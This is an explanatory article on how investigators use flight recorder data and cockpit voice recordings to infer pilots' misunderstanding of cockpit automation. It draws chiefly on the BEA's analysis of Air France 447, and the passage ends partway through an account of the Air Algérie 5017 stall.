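# Flight recorder data and crew misunderstanding of automation in accident investigations

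## What flight recorders capture and what they leave out

Flight recorders are crash-protected devices that record what happens aboard an aircraft so that investigators can reconstruct an accident. Airliners carry two. The flight data recorder (FDR) stores measurements, control inputs and the states of the aircraft's systems, and the cockpit voice recorder (CVR) stores speech, warnings and other sounds in the cockpit. Together they can show to the second when an autopilot disconnected, but not whether the pilot knew why. Air France flight 447 stalled and fell into the Atlantic in 2009. In its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the BEA, France's air accident investigation authority, timed the loss of some automatic systems to 2 h 10 min 05. The BEA also concluded that the crew never diagnosed the stall, although no instrument reading could show this directly.

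The gap in flight recorder data matters because automation does much of the flying on a modern airliner, and a crew that misunderstands it can crash an aircraft that is working properly.

### What the recorders store

The recorders of the early 1960s scratched five or six quantities, such as heading and airspeed, onto metal foil. Magnetic tape and then, from about 1985, memory chips raised the number to several hundred, according to the BEA's 2005 study *Flight Data Recorder Read-Out*. On large aircraft, a separate computer called the acquisition unit collects signals from sensors, switches and other computers. It samples each signal at a fixed interval, converts each sample to a binary number and sends it to the recorder, which only stores it.

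The FDR stores data in four-second frames. Each frame has four one-second parts, each holding between 64 and 512 "words" of 12 bits. To read them, an analyst needs a document called the data frame layout, which lists the word that holds each quantity and the formula for converting it to a measurement. In the BEA's example, airspeed is in word 19 of every one-second part, so the FDR keeps one airspeed per second. Twelve bits can encode any whole number from 0 to 4,095, and the analyst multiplies that number by 0.25006 to get knots, so a stored value of 1,000 means about 250 knots. The BEA often found that airlines had outdated or incomplete layouts, or none, which sometimes delayed the read-out considerably.

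Flight recorders sample some quantities more often than others. IEEE's overview *Flight recording* gives several samples a second for vertical acceleration and one or fewer for quantities that change slowly. For older airliners, US rules, as reprinted by CustomsMobile, require recorders to sample autopilot engagement and the state of the automatic flight controls once a second. A state that began and ended between two samples could leave no trace. The order of two events close together can also be uncertain, because the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix M to Part 121* (2012) requires the recorded data to agree in time only to within one second.

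*Digital flight data recorders for transport category airplanes*, a US rule published online in the eCFR, has a 91-entry list of what an airliner's FDR must store. The list covers the automation fairly well. It includes whether the autopilot is on, how the automatic flight controls and autothrottle are operating, and the altitude, speed, heading and vertical speed that the pilots have selected. It also includes the pilots' control inputs and, on newer aircraft, the force they apply. How much of the list an airliner must record depends on its age. One built after August 2002 must record the first 88 entries, while one built in 1995 must record the first 34, plus any others that its equipment already supplies and has room for. Selected vertical speed is entry 51, so the older airliner may not record it. The FDR keeps at least the last 25 hours of data.

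For the pilots' electronic screens, the list includes only the "display format", meaning which layout was shown, and not the picture itself. The BEA warned that the FDR may take its data from different sensors from those feeding the instruments, so an accurate record of airspeed may not match the airspeed the pilot saw. This mostly affects older aircraft, because newer ones digitise a measurement once and share it among systems.

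The acquisition unit usually sends the same data to a quick access recorder. This device has no crash protection, and its tape, disk or card is easy to remove. Airlines use it for maintenance and for flight data monitoring, the routine analysis of ordinary flights to find hazards before they cause an accident. Some aircraft carry a programmable version, which can change its sampling rate or start recording when a value crosses a threshold.

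The cockpit voice recorder (CVR) has four channels, according to *Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR) and Flight Data Recorders (FDR)*, a reference page from the US National Transportation Safety Board. They carry the pilots' microphones, the radio and an area microphone that picks up the rest of the cockpit. Much of what investigators use from the area microphone is sound other than speech, such as warnings, the landing gear, the click of a switch and the background hum, from which they can work out engine speed. The CVR is also the only standard recorder that captures pilots stating their intentions or remarking on what they see. A US Federal Aviation Administration rule, *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026), raises the required recording time on newly built aircraft from two hours to 25 hours.

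To match a crew remark to a change in the automation, investigators have to put the CVR and FDR recordings on one timeline. CARC, Jordan's aviation regulator, advises having a single laboratory read both, because each helps to check and time the other. The analyst looks for events that appear on both recordings, such as a warning that is heard on the CVR and logged as a change of state on the FDR. A radio call can also be used, since the US list of required FDR parameters includes either the press of the transmit button or some other synchronisation reference.

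If the FDR samples the radio transmit button once a second, one radio call fixes the offset between the flight data and cockpit voice recordings only to within a second. Ten calls at irregular moments narrow it, because few offsets fit all ten. The NTSB's *Journal of Accident Investigation* published a mathematical method for this in 2006, based on cross-correlation, which means sliding one series of data along the other until the two match best.

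### Who investigates, and for what purpose

The rules for international civil aviation rest on the Chicago Convention, a 1944 treaty. Its *Annex 13* (2024), published by ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, requires the country where an accident happens to open a safety investigation, though that country may delegate the work. If the aircraft came down outside any country's territory, the duty falls to the country that registered it, which is why France investigated the loss of Air France 447. The countries of the airline, the designer and the manufacturer may each appoint a representative to take part. The investigating authority must be independent of the aviation regulator and must arrange for the recorders to be read without delay. In March 2026 ICAO approved an amendment, effective November 2028, that adds guidance for countries with a conflict of interest.

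Under Annex 13, the sole objective of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, and the inquiry is kept separate from any proceedings about blame or liability. Investigators therefore need to examine what the pilots understood. A court might only need to establish that a pilot pressed the wrong button, but investigators also need to know why it looked like the right one, since other crews will be using the same panel.

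### Automation and its modes

An autopilot moves the aircraft's control surfaces to reach or hold a target, such as a heading or an altitude. An autothrottle, which Airbus calls autothrust, sets engine thrust. The flight director displays steering guidance as a pair of bars on the pilot's main screen, which the pilot can follow by hand with the autopilot off. Crews enter targets one at a time on a panel, or program a whole route into a flight management system.

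All of this equipment works in modes, or distinct ways of operating. For example, one autopilot mode descends at a chosen number of feet per minute, and another descends at a chosen angle. In a mode that Airbus calls open descent, the engines go to idle and the autopilot raises or lowers the nose to hold the airspeed, so the aircraft descends as steeply as needed to maintain that speed. A strip on the pilot's main screen, called the mode display, shows which modes are active.

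Pilots do not choose every change of mode. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, a set of studies for NASA, described systems that switch modes on reaching a programmed altitude or to keep the aircraft out of an unsafe condition. The same pilot action can also have different effects at different times. On one type of aircraft, they wrote, a pilot could enter open descent in three ways: by selecting a lower altitude and pulling the altitude knob, by pulling the speed knob while a mode for fast altitude changes was active, or just by selecting a lower altitude while the aircraft was already closing on the previous target. Sarter and Woods linked the third way to a 1990 crash at Bangalore, in which the pilot apparently did not realise that he had changed the mode.

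Psychologists had studied simpler cases of this problem since around 1980, mostly in devices such as word processors. Donald Norman used the term "mode error" for an action that would be right in one mode but is wrong in the machine's current mode, such as typing a command into a program that is waiting for text. Sarter and Woods argued that this idea was too narrow for aircraft, because a pilot can also go wrong by doing nothing. Unlike a word processor, which waits for its user, cockpit automation can change mode by itself and then fly for a long time without further instructions.

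*Mode confusion* means believing that the automation is in one mode when it is in another. It stems from the pilot's *mental model*, the working picture of what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next. The pilot needs that picture to interpret the mode display, because a three-letter label is of little use to someone who does not know what the mode will do at the next altitude.

An *automation surprise* comes later, when the automation does something its operator did not expect or fails to do what the operator expected. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, found that the risk is greatest when the automation acts without an immediate instruction, the crew's mental model has gaps, and feedback about what the system is doing is weak. They also found that crews usually discover their mistake from the behaviour of the aircraft,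 for instance when it flies through the altitude where it should have levelled off, and seldom from the displays. A pilot asking "What is it doing now?" on the CVR therefore shows when the crew discovered a misunderstanding that may have begun minutes earlier, and the recording may contain no such question if the crew never discovered it.

### Four things to keep apart

An accident involving automation raises four separate questions of fact, and the recorders cover them very unevenly.

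| Question | What the recorders normally hold |
|---|---|
| What did the system do? | Most of it: modes, selected targets, control positions and the aircraft's movements |
| What did it display? | Part of it: warnings and the layout of the screens, but not the full picture |
| What did the pilot notice? | Nothing directly; a remark or a prompt reaction may give it away |
| What did the pilot believe? | Nothing directly; speech on the CVR may contain fragments |

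It is easy to confuse what a pilot noticed with what the pilot believed. A pilot can read the mode display correctly and still be wrong about what that mode does. A brighter label would not correct that misunderstanding, because it would help only a pilot who had missed the old one. It is also possible to overlook the display and still have a correct belief about the mode, from habit or from the feel of the aircraft.

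A small invented case shows how all four can differ. A knob has two modes and one display window. In one mode, "25" means a descent of 2,500 feet per minute, and in the other it means a descent angle of 2.5 degrees. The knob resembles a real selector that Sarter and Woods described, on which pilots entered either a vertical speed or a descent angle through the same display and the two entries looked almost alike. An aircraft is 5,000 feet above the ground, moving at 180 knots. The pilot wants the 2.5-degree angle, which at that speed would bring the aircraft down at about 800 feet per minute, but the knob is in the vertical-speed mode.

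The system begins descending at 2,500 feet per minute, and the window displays "25" beside a tiny label for vertical speed. The pilot notices the digits but not the label, and believes that the aircraft is on a gentle slope and would take more than six minutes to reach the ground, when it would actually take two.

An FDR that stores the selected targets would show that the aircraft was in vertical speed mode with a target of 2,500 feet per minute, and that it followed that target. With the design documents, an investigator could also work out what was displayed in the window. But the data would be identical if a pilot who was running late had chosen 2,500 feet per minute on purpose and then lost track of the altitude. The remedy for a pilot who meant to set an angle is a better selector, while the remedy for the pilot who was running late is probably closer monitoring of altitude. If the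 CVR recorded the words "two and a half degrees", that would be strong evidence that the pilot meant to set an angle, but "descending" alone would be consistent with both explanations.

An investigator who already knows how the flight ended sees the mode, the target and the falling altitude plotted on one page, and the crew's mistake looks incredible. Woods and Sarter listed the comments that such reviewers tend to make, including the complaint that all the necessary data were available and nobody put them together. But the availability of data belongs in the second row of the table, and it doesn't settle the third and fourth.

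Investigators therefore look for evidence beyond the recorded parameters. They can use the recorded data and the system's design to reconstruct what the displays showed, and listen to the CVR for signs of what the crew saw and expected. If pilots survived, investigators can interview them, allowing for the ways memory can distort such an event. Design and certification documents record what engineers assumed pilots would notice and how quickly they would react, and simulator tests show what other pilots do in the same situation. Recordings from ordinary flights, incident reports and surveys can show whether other crews have been confused in the same way and recovered. Court proceedings sometimes add sworn testimony and company documents, though their purpose differs from that of a safety investigation.

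## Air France 447: reconstructing what the pilots saw and why they misread it

Nobody survived Air France 447, so the BEA had to use the recorders, other equipment in the wreckage and reports from crews who had experienced similar events to infer what the pilots understood. Salvage teams raised the two recorders from a depth of 3,900 metres in May 2011, 23 months after the accident. The FDR held about 1,300 parameters and the CVR about two hours of sound, and because many alarms appeared on both, analysts could align the two recordings to about a tenth of a second. The BEA published a sequence of events that July, but decided that it still did not understand the pilots' behaviour well enough. It then set up a human factors group made up of pilots, a specialist in cognitive science, a doctor and its own investigators.

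### From the autopilot disconnection to the sea

The aircraft, an Airbus A330 with 228 people aboard, was cruising at 35,000 feet, at night and in cloud. The captain was on a rest break. The copilot in the right seat, who had 807 hours on the type, was flying, while the copilot in the left seat, who had 4,479, was monitoring.

An A330 measures its airspeed with three Pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. Each probe supplies a separate speed calculation. Just after 2:10:03, the measured speeds began to drop sharply, probably because ice crystals had blocked the tubes, according to the BEA. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The flight computers compare the speeds, and the autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05 because they no longer agreed. The autothrust disconnected a few seconds later.

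The same fault changed the *flight control law*, the rules by which computers convert the pilot's sidestick movements into movements of the control surfaces. In normal law, the computers limit the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the air meets the wing. If that angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. Normal law prevents this even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. The A330 had switched to a form of "alternate law" without that limit, which left the crew with only a stall warning.

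The aircraft rolled to the right, and the pilot flying said "I have the controls". He moved the stick from side to side, almost to its stops, and pulled it back. The nose rose to 11 degrees above the horizon within ten seconds, and the aircraft soon climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute. A BEA simulation indicated that without his inputs the pitch and altitude would have changed little, so turbulence does not account for the climb.

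At 2:10:16 the monitoring pilot said "we've lost the speeds". He then noticed the climb and asked the pilot flying several times to go down. The pilot flying pushed the nose down enough to slow the climb but not to stop it. The left-hand speed display, which had been wrong for 29 seconds, became correct again at 2:10:36 and showed 223 knots.

From 2:10:51, the stall warning (a synthetic voice repeating "stall", followed by a cricket sound) played continuously for 54 seconds. The pilot flying selected full thrust and kept pulling back, and the aircraft reached about 38,000 feet before it started to fall.

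When the captain returned at 2:11:42, the aircraft was passing 35,000 feet and descending at about 10,000 feet per minute, with an angle of attack above 40 degrees. The angle stayed at around 40 degrees during the descent, and the nose was often above the horizon. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28. Nobody on the cockpit voice recording mentions the stall warning or the airframe shaking that accompanied the stall.

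### Rebuilding the screens

The FDR did not separately record the speed on the right-hand screen, in front of the pilot flying. It recorded the left-hand speed and, if that became invalid, switched to the right-hand speed without marking the change. To recover the missing values, the BEA examined two flight guidance computers from the wreckage. Analysts used fault messages in the memory chips to work out which speed sources each computer had rejected. The messages lacked accurate times, so the analysts dated them by matching them to the FDR and CVR. They also used maintenance messages that the aircraft had transmitted during the flight.

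This method produced limits for the right-hand speed but no full curve. The right-hand probe began to freeze between 2:10:03.5 and 2:10:05 and had cleared for good by 2:10:46 at the latest, with at least one brief recovery in between. The BEA drew up one profile with the longest possible icing and another with the shortest, but could not say which was more likely. Just before the long stall warning, the monitoring pilot switched the right-hand screen to the third probe, which was still blocked. He unintentionally prolonged the false reading just as the original source was recovering. The pilot flying's screen displayed a wrong speed for up to 61 seconds in total.

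An arrow beside the speed predicts what the speed will be in ten seconds. When the right-hand reading suddenly recovered, this arrow would have jumped upwards, and the BEA calculated that it probably indicated acceleration around the time the stall warning began, although the aircraft was slowing down.

The flight director was harder to reconstruct. The FDR recorded whether the bars were visible, but not where they pointed. Analysts recalculated their position from the active modes, the targets and the available speeds. Because they had only partial data on the right-hand speed, they could give only upper and lower limits for the horizontal bar's position. These limits were close together for some periods, but for two short periods only the upper limit was known.

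The bars vanished whenever fewer than two of the three air data sources were valid, because the guidance computers need two to calculate them. The flight director itself stayed switched on, with its buttons lit. About a second after enough sources agreed again, the bars came back without any action by the crew, whereas a pilot had to press a button to get the autopilot or autothrust back. The BEA's reconstruction gives this sequence:

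| Time | Bars | Vertical mode behind them |
|---|---|---|
| Until 2:10:08 | Visible | Hold cruise altitude |
| 2:10:08 to 2:10:17 | Absent | |
| 2:10:17 to 2:10:21 | Visible | Return to cruise altitude |
| 2:10:21 to 2:10:26 | Absent | |
| 2:10:26 to 2:10:36 | Visible | Vertical speed, +6,000 ft/min |
| 2:10:36 to 2:10:42 | Absent | |
| 2:10:42 to 2:10:43 | Visible | Vertical speed, +1,400 ft/min |
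| 2:10:43 to 2:10:47 | Absent | |
| 2:10:47 to 2:11:40 | Visible | Vertical speed, +1,400 ft/min |
| 2:11:40 to 2:12:52 | Absent | |
| 2:12:52 to 2:12:58 | Visible | Vertical speed, +1,400 ft/min |
| 2:12:58 to 2:13:57 | Absent | |
| 2:13:57 to 2:13:58 | Visible | Unknown: the FDR sampled the mode too seldom |
| 2:13:58 to the end | Absent | |

Until 2:10:21 the flight director bars guided the pilot towards the cruise altitude. When they returned at 2:10:26, the aircraft was climbing at about 6,000 feet per minute, and the new mode's target was that same climb rate. The pitch bar at first indicated nose-down, and the pilot's inputs agreed with it, but it then indicated nose-up. From 2:10:42 the target was a climb of 1,400 feet per minute, and this was still the target when the stall warning began. The bars looked the same as before, so only the mode display showed the change, and neither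 pilot read it out. A pilot who thought the bars were leading him back to 35,000 feet would have been experiencing mode confusion and would have followed them into a climb.

Fault messages appear on a separate screen, which has room for seven lines. The FDR did not store their order, so the BEA derived it from the logic of the computers, assuming that no pilot had cleared a message. Several computers had detected that the airspeeds disagreed, but the screen listed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and the change to alternate law. The screen also gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which could have led a crew to think that flying too fast was the main danger.

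Investigators can make mistakes when they infer a crew's actions from automated messages. Before it had the recorders, the BEA took one transmitted maintenance message to mean, in part, that the crew had selected a different display mode. It later learned that the computers send this message regardless of whether the crew has selected that mode, and the FDR confirmed that the crew had never selected it.

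### Why the stall warning stopped during the stall

The warning computer compares the highest valid angle of attack with a threshold that depends on the Mach number, the aircraft's speed as a fraction of the speed of sound. At Mach 0.8, the normal cruise angle is only about 1.5 degrees below the threshold. The threshold is much higher at very low Mach numbers.

The stall warning sounded at 2:10:10.4 and again at 2:10:13, each time for less than a second. Given the measured angle of attack, the second warning should have continued until about 2:10:15.5, and another should have sounded from 2:10:17 to 2:10:19. The BEA concluded that all three Mach values had probably become falsely low because of ice. The stall warning threshold then jumped to about 10 degrees, well above the actual angle, and the warning stopped. The FDR's stall warning parameter did not register either warning, and analysts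 identified them from the CVR.

A different rule took effect later. If all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, the computers treat every angle of attack as invalid and the stall warning cannot sound. The designers included this rule because the sensors cannot measure the angle properly without enough airflow and might set off false alarms. In the deep stall, the measured speeds fell below 60 knots while the true angle of attack was about 40 degrees, so the warning stopped at about the time the captain entered the cockpit.

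The stall warning could then return when a pilot correctly pushed the nose down. This reduced the angle of attack and raised the measured speeds, so at least one angle-of-attack reading became valid again. That reading was still far above the threshold, so the warning sounded. Pulling the nose up made the speeds invalid and silenced it. The warning returned ten times after 2:11:45, and on at least two occasions the pilot flying appears to have responded with a nose-up input. No valid reading was below 35 degrees in this period, so the warning was correct each time.

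This reversal, which made the correct action seem wrong, can explain only the last part of the flight. The warning had already sounded continuously for 54 seconds before the reversal began, and the BEA considered that by the time the captain returned it was "doubtless already too late" to recover.

### Why the pilot kept the nose up

Just before the first pull on the stick, the nose had dropped by about 2 degrees in turbulence. The blocked probes also disturbed the altitude calculation, so the right-hand screen showed a loss of about 330 feet that had not happened. A startled pilot might well try to regain that height. The BEA found this initial reaction "fairly easily understood" but wrote that its persistence was not.

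It was able to exclude two mechanical explanations with reasonable confidence. Marks on the wreckage of the right-hand seat indicated that it had been in a suitable position for a man of his build. The FDR data from the control check before take-off showed that when he moved the stick sideways he did not also pull it back by accident. That left several possibilities:

- His attention was on the roll, the speed or the fault messages.
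- He was carrying out, perhaps half-consciously, an earlier wish to climb.
- He was drawn towards clear sky, since the aircraft was near the top of the cloud.
- Trying to make sense of the situation left him too little attention for flying.
- Turbulence altered his sense of how the aircraft was responding.

The voice recording best supports the explanation that the pilot flying (PF) wanted to climb. From about 1:35 onwards, more than half an hour before the autopilot disconnected, he repeatedly brought up flight levels and the temperature, and he considered asking for 36,000 feet, a non-standard level. But after it disconnected, he never said that he meant to climb, and he agreed when his colleague told him to descend. The BEA left open "whether the PF's nose-up inputs were deliberate or not". The FDR recorded the movement of the stick, which would have been the same under any of the five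 explanations.

### Why nobody acted on the stall warning

The pilots may not have registered the stall warning. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot disconnection and the long stall warning. At 2:10:47 one of the pilots pressed a lit button that cancels a caution light, next to the unlit button that would have silenced the altitude alert. This may have been a reflex or a failed attempt to silence the alert. The BEA cited laboratory studies in which people under heavy visual workload missed sounds, and Sébastien David, who led the human factors group, suggested in AIN's *Air France 447 Probe Raises Questions about Stall Warning Ergonomics* (2012) that the pilots may have been too absorbed in visual information to process the sound.

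Some evidence suggests that the pilot flying did hear the stall warning. Shortly after it began, he selected full thrust, which is part of the stall response pilots learn for low altitude. A few seconds later he asked, "I'm in TOGA, right?" (TOGA is the full-thrust setting). The BEA thought the warning had probably prompted the thrust change. There is no comparable evidence that the monitoring pilot, who was busy calling the captain, heard it.

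Even if the pilots heard the stall warning, they may have dismissed it. The two short warnings at the start may have made it seem unreliable. After them, the monitoring pilot asked, "What is that?" The BEA interpreted this more as a sign that he thought the warning irrelevant than that he failed to recognise it. He may have believed that the aircraft was still in normal law and could not stall. He read out the change to alternate law soon afterwards, but the pilot flying may not have absorbed what it implied.

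The pilot flying may also have thought the aircraft was going too fast. He had reduced thrust four seconds before the long warning, the speed arrow probably indicated acceleration, and pilots learned in training to associate shaking with excessive speed as well as with a stall. The clearest evidence is his remark "I have the impression we have speed", after which he cut the thrust to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes. However, he said this 51 seconds after the warning began, so while it is good evidence of what he believed by then, it is much weaker evidence of what he believed when the warning started. The earlier thrust reduction is ambiguous too, since he might have been trying to obey the request to descend.

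Finally, he may have been following the flight director. During the warning the aircraft's symbol on his screen stayed close to the horizontal bar, on average slightly above it. But the bar's position could also have reminded him of the 12.5-degree pitch angle he would have learned as part of the stall procedure for take-off, and aiming for that angle would have produced much the same stick movements as following the bar.

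These explanations can overlap, and the BEA did not choose one. It wrote that he combined actions suited to excessive speed with actions suited to a stall. It was also more confident about the flight director in its analysis, where it wrote that "it seems likely that the flight director exerted an influence", than in its recommendations, which include the phrase "even if it is not sure that the crew followed the orders". The second wording fits the evidence better, because the position of the bars was itself an estimate.

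Retellings of the accident can omit the BEA's hedges. Lacagnina (2012) wrote in *Sustained Stall*, an article for the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine, that the pilot "inadvertently" commanded the steep climb, and that the crew either thought the warnings were false or mistook the shaking for a sign of excessive speed. The BEA had settled neither point and had left open the possibility that the crew never registered the warning.

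Some remedies do not depend much on whether the pilot followed the flight director bars. Bars that indicate nose-up during a stall are a hazard either way, and the BEA recommended reviewing the flight director's logic so that during a stall warning they would either disappear or indicate the right action. It also asked for a review of the rule that disables the stall warning at very low measured speeds, and for a dedicated visual stall warning.

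### Would another crew have done the same?

The human factors group asked what would probably have happened "if another crew were substituted for this one". It asked because changes to the cockpit or to every airline's training might achieve little if only these two pilots would have acted as they did. But if most crews would have done the same, the safety system depended on behaviour that was unrealistic to expect of pilots.

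One of the BEA's two sets of comparisons consisted of 13 earlier cases of unreliable airspeed in cruise on A330s and A340s from five airlines, with both recorded data and crew reports. In all 13, the autopilot disconnected without action by the crew. The data and reports showed no sign that any crew had carried out the unreliable airspeed procedure, and four crews did not identify the problem as unreliable airspeed. The stall warning sounded in nine cases, but all 13 aircraft stayed within their flight envelope, the range of speeds and altitudes in which they can fly safely. Apart from some deliberate descents, their altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet.

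For the other set, the BEA compared reports and statements from crews in 17 similar events, only two of which were also among the 13. Crews found the situation hard to analyse and rarely used the procedure. Some could not decide which procedure applied amid so many warnings. Others were certain their speeds were wrong, so they saw no need for a procedure called "unreliable airspeed". Crews noticed the stall warning, but it surprised them and many thought it inconsistent with the rest of the situation. The BEA reported these as trends, without counts, so "many" could mean anything from a large minority to nearly everyone.

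The BEA concluded from this evidence that the crew's surprise at the disconnection "cannot be considered as specific to this crew", and it judged the same of their failure to apply the procedure. It also thought other crews were likely not to react to the first, short stall warnings. These conclusions are well supported, because other crews faced nearly the same stimulus and many responded in the same way.

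There is much less evidence for the two behaviours that led to the crash, the sustained nose-up input and the lack of response to a continuous warning. None of the 13 crews lost control. Five descended deliberately, and the BEA noted that these descents followed a stall warning, so at least some crews seem to have acted on it. The closest parallel is a 2003 flight by the Brazilian airline TAM, which the BEA described separately because there was no crew report. Both pilots pulled back when the autopilot disconnected, one of them to the stop, and the nose rose to 13 degrees. When the stall warning sounded, they pushed the nose down hard, and their altitude varied by less than 600 feet. The case supports the idea that startled pilots pull too hard, but counts against the idea that they usually keep pulling.

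The 13 uneventful outcomes do not show that the danger was small, however. Even in a random sample, which this was not, 13 successes out of 13 would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about one in five, at the 95% confidence level. None of those crews had to deal with a fully developed stall at high altitude, for which the Air France copilots had no training. The comparison supports a conclusion about the design of the safety system, which relied on crews to recognise the fault and apply a procedure they seldom applied, but not the claim that a typical crew would have crashed.

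### Recording what the pilots saw

Because the reconstruction was difficult, the BEA recommended changes to flight recorders. In 2011 it asked the European and American regulators to require recorders to capture the position of the flight director bars, and the flight parameters shown on the right-hand screen as well as the left. It also asked them to consider requiring data from every air data and inertial source that the aircraft's systems use. It separately recommended to ICAO that a camera record the instrument panel. The BEA remarked that investigators had made many such requests over the previous ten years "without any real progress".

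With those additions, the BEA could have compared the pilot's stick movements and thrust changes with the flight director bars and speed shown on his display. It would no longer have needed two icing profiles. It would still have had to decide whether he was following the bar or aiming for a remembered pitch angle, because the pitch the bar called for was so close to that angle.

ICAO was the first to act on recording displays in general. In 2018 its Council adopted provisions on "flight crew-machine interface recordings" for commercial aeroplanes, according to GlobalSpec, an online catalogue of engineering standards. Image recording systems could by then capture the screens, which could preserve the flight director bars and the speed displayed to each pilot, although experience with such recordings was limited. The BEA could not have determined where the bars were from the display format,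 which the American list of FDR parameters requires.

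## Cockpit voice recordings as evidence of belief

The best evidence that the pilot flying on Air France 447 wanted to climb was what he said before the emergency. Such talk is the closest thing to a statement of belief on a standard flight recorder. Before investigators can use it, they have to agree on what was said, who said it and when.

### From sound to transcript

In the United States, a listening group writes the transcript, following the NTSB's *Cockpit Voice Recorder Handbook for Aviation Accident Investigations* (2019). A specialist first copies the recording without filtering it, and senior officials decide which part to transcribe. The group usually has one member each from the FAA, the manufacturer, the airline and the pilots' union. At least one member should be a pilot qualified on the aircraft model, and some usually know the crew's voices. The accident crew may not join,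 but surviving members can listen later and comment. The NTSB puts their comments in the accompanying report and does not change the transcript.

The group plays the whole recording once without stopping, then writes down the words and sounds by consensus, without interpreting them. If members hear a phrase differently, the transcript can include both versions, but NTSB directors decide whether both appear in the final transcript. A transcript with no disputed words therefore doesn't prove that all the members heard the same thing.

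Each pilot's microphone has its own channel, which often identifies the speaker. But one voice can reach several microphones, and the transcript lists only the source with the clearest sound. If only the area microphone picked up a remark, the group transcribing the recording depends on members who can recognise the voice.

The NTSB uses the wording "sound similar to" for sounds other than speech, and it wants a noise to be recognisable out of context before anyone ties it to a particular action. This prevents circular reasoning. If listeners label a faint click "autopilot disconnect" because the FDR shows a disconnection at that second, the click cannot independently confirm the flight data.

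A recorder specialist, working apart from the group, puts the transcript and the flight data on one timeline. The meaning of a remark can depend on the order of events. A pilot who names a mode before it changes was expecting the change, while one who names it afterwards may just be reading the screen.

Translation can also change the meaning of a recording. When the NTSB assists a foreign inquiry, the country in charge can write the transcript in its own language and choose whether to have it translated. The Spanish word "desconectó", for example, can mean that he, she or it disconnected something. An English translator has to choose a pronoun, and may unintentionally determine whether the speaker appears to blame a colleague or the autopilot.

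The NTSB can cut swearing and talk it considers irrelevant from a cockpit voice recorder transcript before publishing it. Congress has barred the NTSB from releasing the audio, so outside researchers get the words and times without the tone of voice.

### How the words were spoken

The linguist Maurice Nevile argued that ordinary transcripts of cockpit recordings leave out useful evidence. In *Communication in context* (2006), a report for Australia's transport safety investigators, he noted that these transcripts typically give the speaker, the starting time and the words. He also wrote that most analysis of crew talk had relied on subjective interpretation.

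A more systematic method is speech analysis, in which analysts measure a speaker's pitch, loudness, syllables per second, slips of the tongue and response time, and compare them with samples of the same person's normal speech. Researchers have used it to look for signs of stress, heavy workload, alcohol and lack of oxygen. It could help establish when a pilot became alarmed, but not why, because a pilot who has correctly diagnosed a stall has as much reason to sound frightened as one who has not.

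Investigators can also sort each utterance by its function, such as command, observation or question, and track how the proportion of each changes during the flight. Nevile thought this useful but limited, because investigators often lack comparison figures for similar crews in similar situations.

His own proposal was conversation analysis, a method from sociology. The analyst times pauses to a tenth of a second and marks overlaps, hesitations and changes of pitch, then studies each response as evidence of how the listener understood the previous remark. Claims about what someone thought must be based on the talk itself.

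In a sample transcript of a normal approach in Nevile's report, a controller tells the crew to slow to final approach speed and clears them for a visual approach. The captain repeats the speed instruction correctly over the radio. More than 25 seconds later he says to the copilot, "oh he said final approach speed", as if he had only just registered the instruction or noticed that they were not following it. The copilot, who is flying, later asks whether they are cleared for the visual approach. An investigator with only the radio recording might have taken the captain's correct reply as proof that both pilots had understood.

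### What speech can establish, and what silence cannot

A stated intention is the most useful kind of remark, particularly if it comes before the action, because it can distinguish a deliberate choice from a slip. A pilot who names the active mode has at least noticed it, as the captain did at Nagoya in 1994 when he pointed out that the copilot had triggered the go-around lever. A surprised question shows that the aircraft has done something the speaker did not expect.

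Speech has its own weaknesses as evidence. Pilots talk to coordinate their work, so they may leave out what they assume the other pilot already knows. They can also misspeak, agree out of politeness or read out a label without thinking.

Silence is much harder to interpret. Pilots who never mention a warning may have missed or dismissed it, as on Air France 447, or they may have understood it and been too busy to discuss it. Nevile reported that people in ordinary conversation can treat a gap of 0.3 or 0.4 seconds as a sign of trouble, but long silences are routine in a cockpit. He advised checking what happened just before and after a silence and whether someone was busy with the instruments.

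Many airlines require pilots to read changes on the mode display aloud, so that both know what the automation is doing. These call-outs also leave a timed record on the CVR of which changes the pilots noticed. Because call-outs are required, silence after a change is somewhat stronger evidence that the pilots missed it.

A missing call-out is stronger evidence that a pilot missed a mode change when the crew routinely announces such changes. Suppose a pilot who notices a change announces it with probability *p*, and a pilot who misses it never does. Silence is then 1/(1 − *p*) times as likely from a pilot who missed the change as from one who noticed it. This ratio is 20 if *p* is 0.95, which makes silence strong evidence that the pilot missed the change, but only about 1.3 if *p* is 0.25, which makes it very weak evidence. Investigators can estimate *p* from call-outs earlier in the same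 flight, but the estimate will probably be too high for an emergency, when busy pilots omit call-outs for changes they have noticed.

A call-out that the crew did make is good evidence that someone read the label, but not that they understood the mode.

### Air Algérie 5017: flight data without voices

On 24 July 2014 an MD-83 flying from Ouagadougou to Algiers stalled at night and crashed in Mali, killing all 116 people aboard. The Spanish airline Swiftair was operating the flight for Air Algérie. Mali led the investigation, with technical help from the BEA. The FDR data were usable, but the CVR had been faulty since before take-off. Its erase mechanism did not properly remove old sound before new sound was recorded, according to *MD83, en route, near Gossi Mali, 2014*, the aviation safety website SKYbrary's summary of the official report.

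The investigators could explain what the automation did. About two minutes after the aircraft levelled off at 31,000 feet, the thrust reading for the right engine became false, probably because ice crystals had blocked a pressure sensor in the engine's nose. The left engine's reading followed about 55 seconds later, according to the accident database Aviation Safety Network. The autothrottle limited thrust to keep these false readings below their maximum, so the engines produced less thrust than the aircraft needed to fly level. As the speed fell, the autopilot kept raising the nose to hold the altitude, until the wing stalled.

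The stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, activated at 200 knots, and the stall warning followed three seconds later. The autopilot stayed engaged for 25 seconds after the shaker started. By the time the crew took over, the angle of attack was 25 degrees, and their inputs were mainly nose-up when recovery required nose-down.

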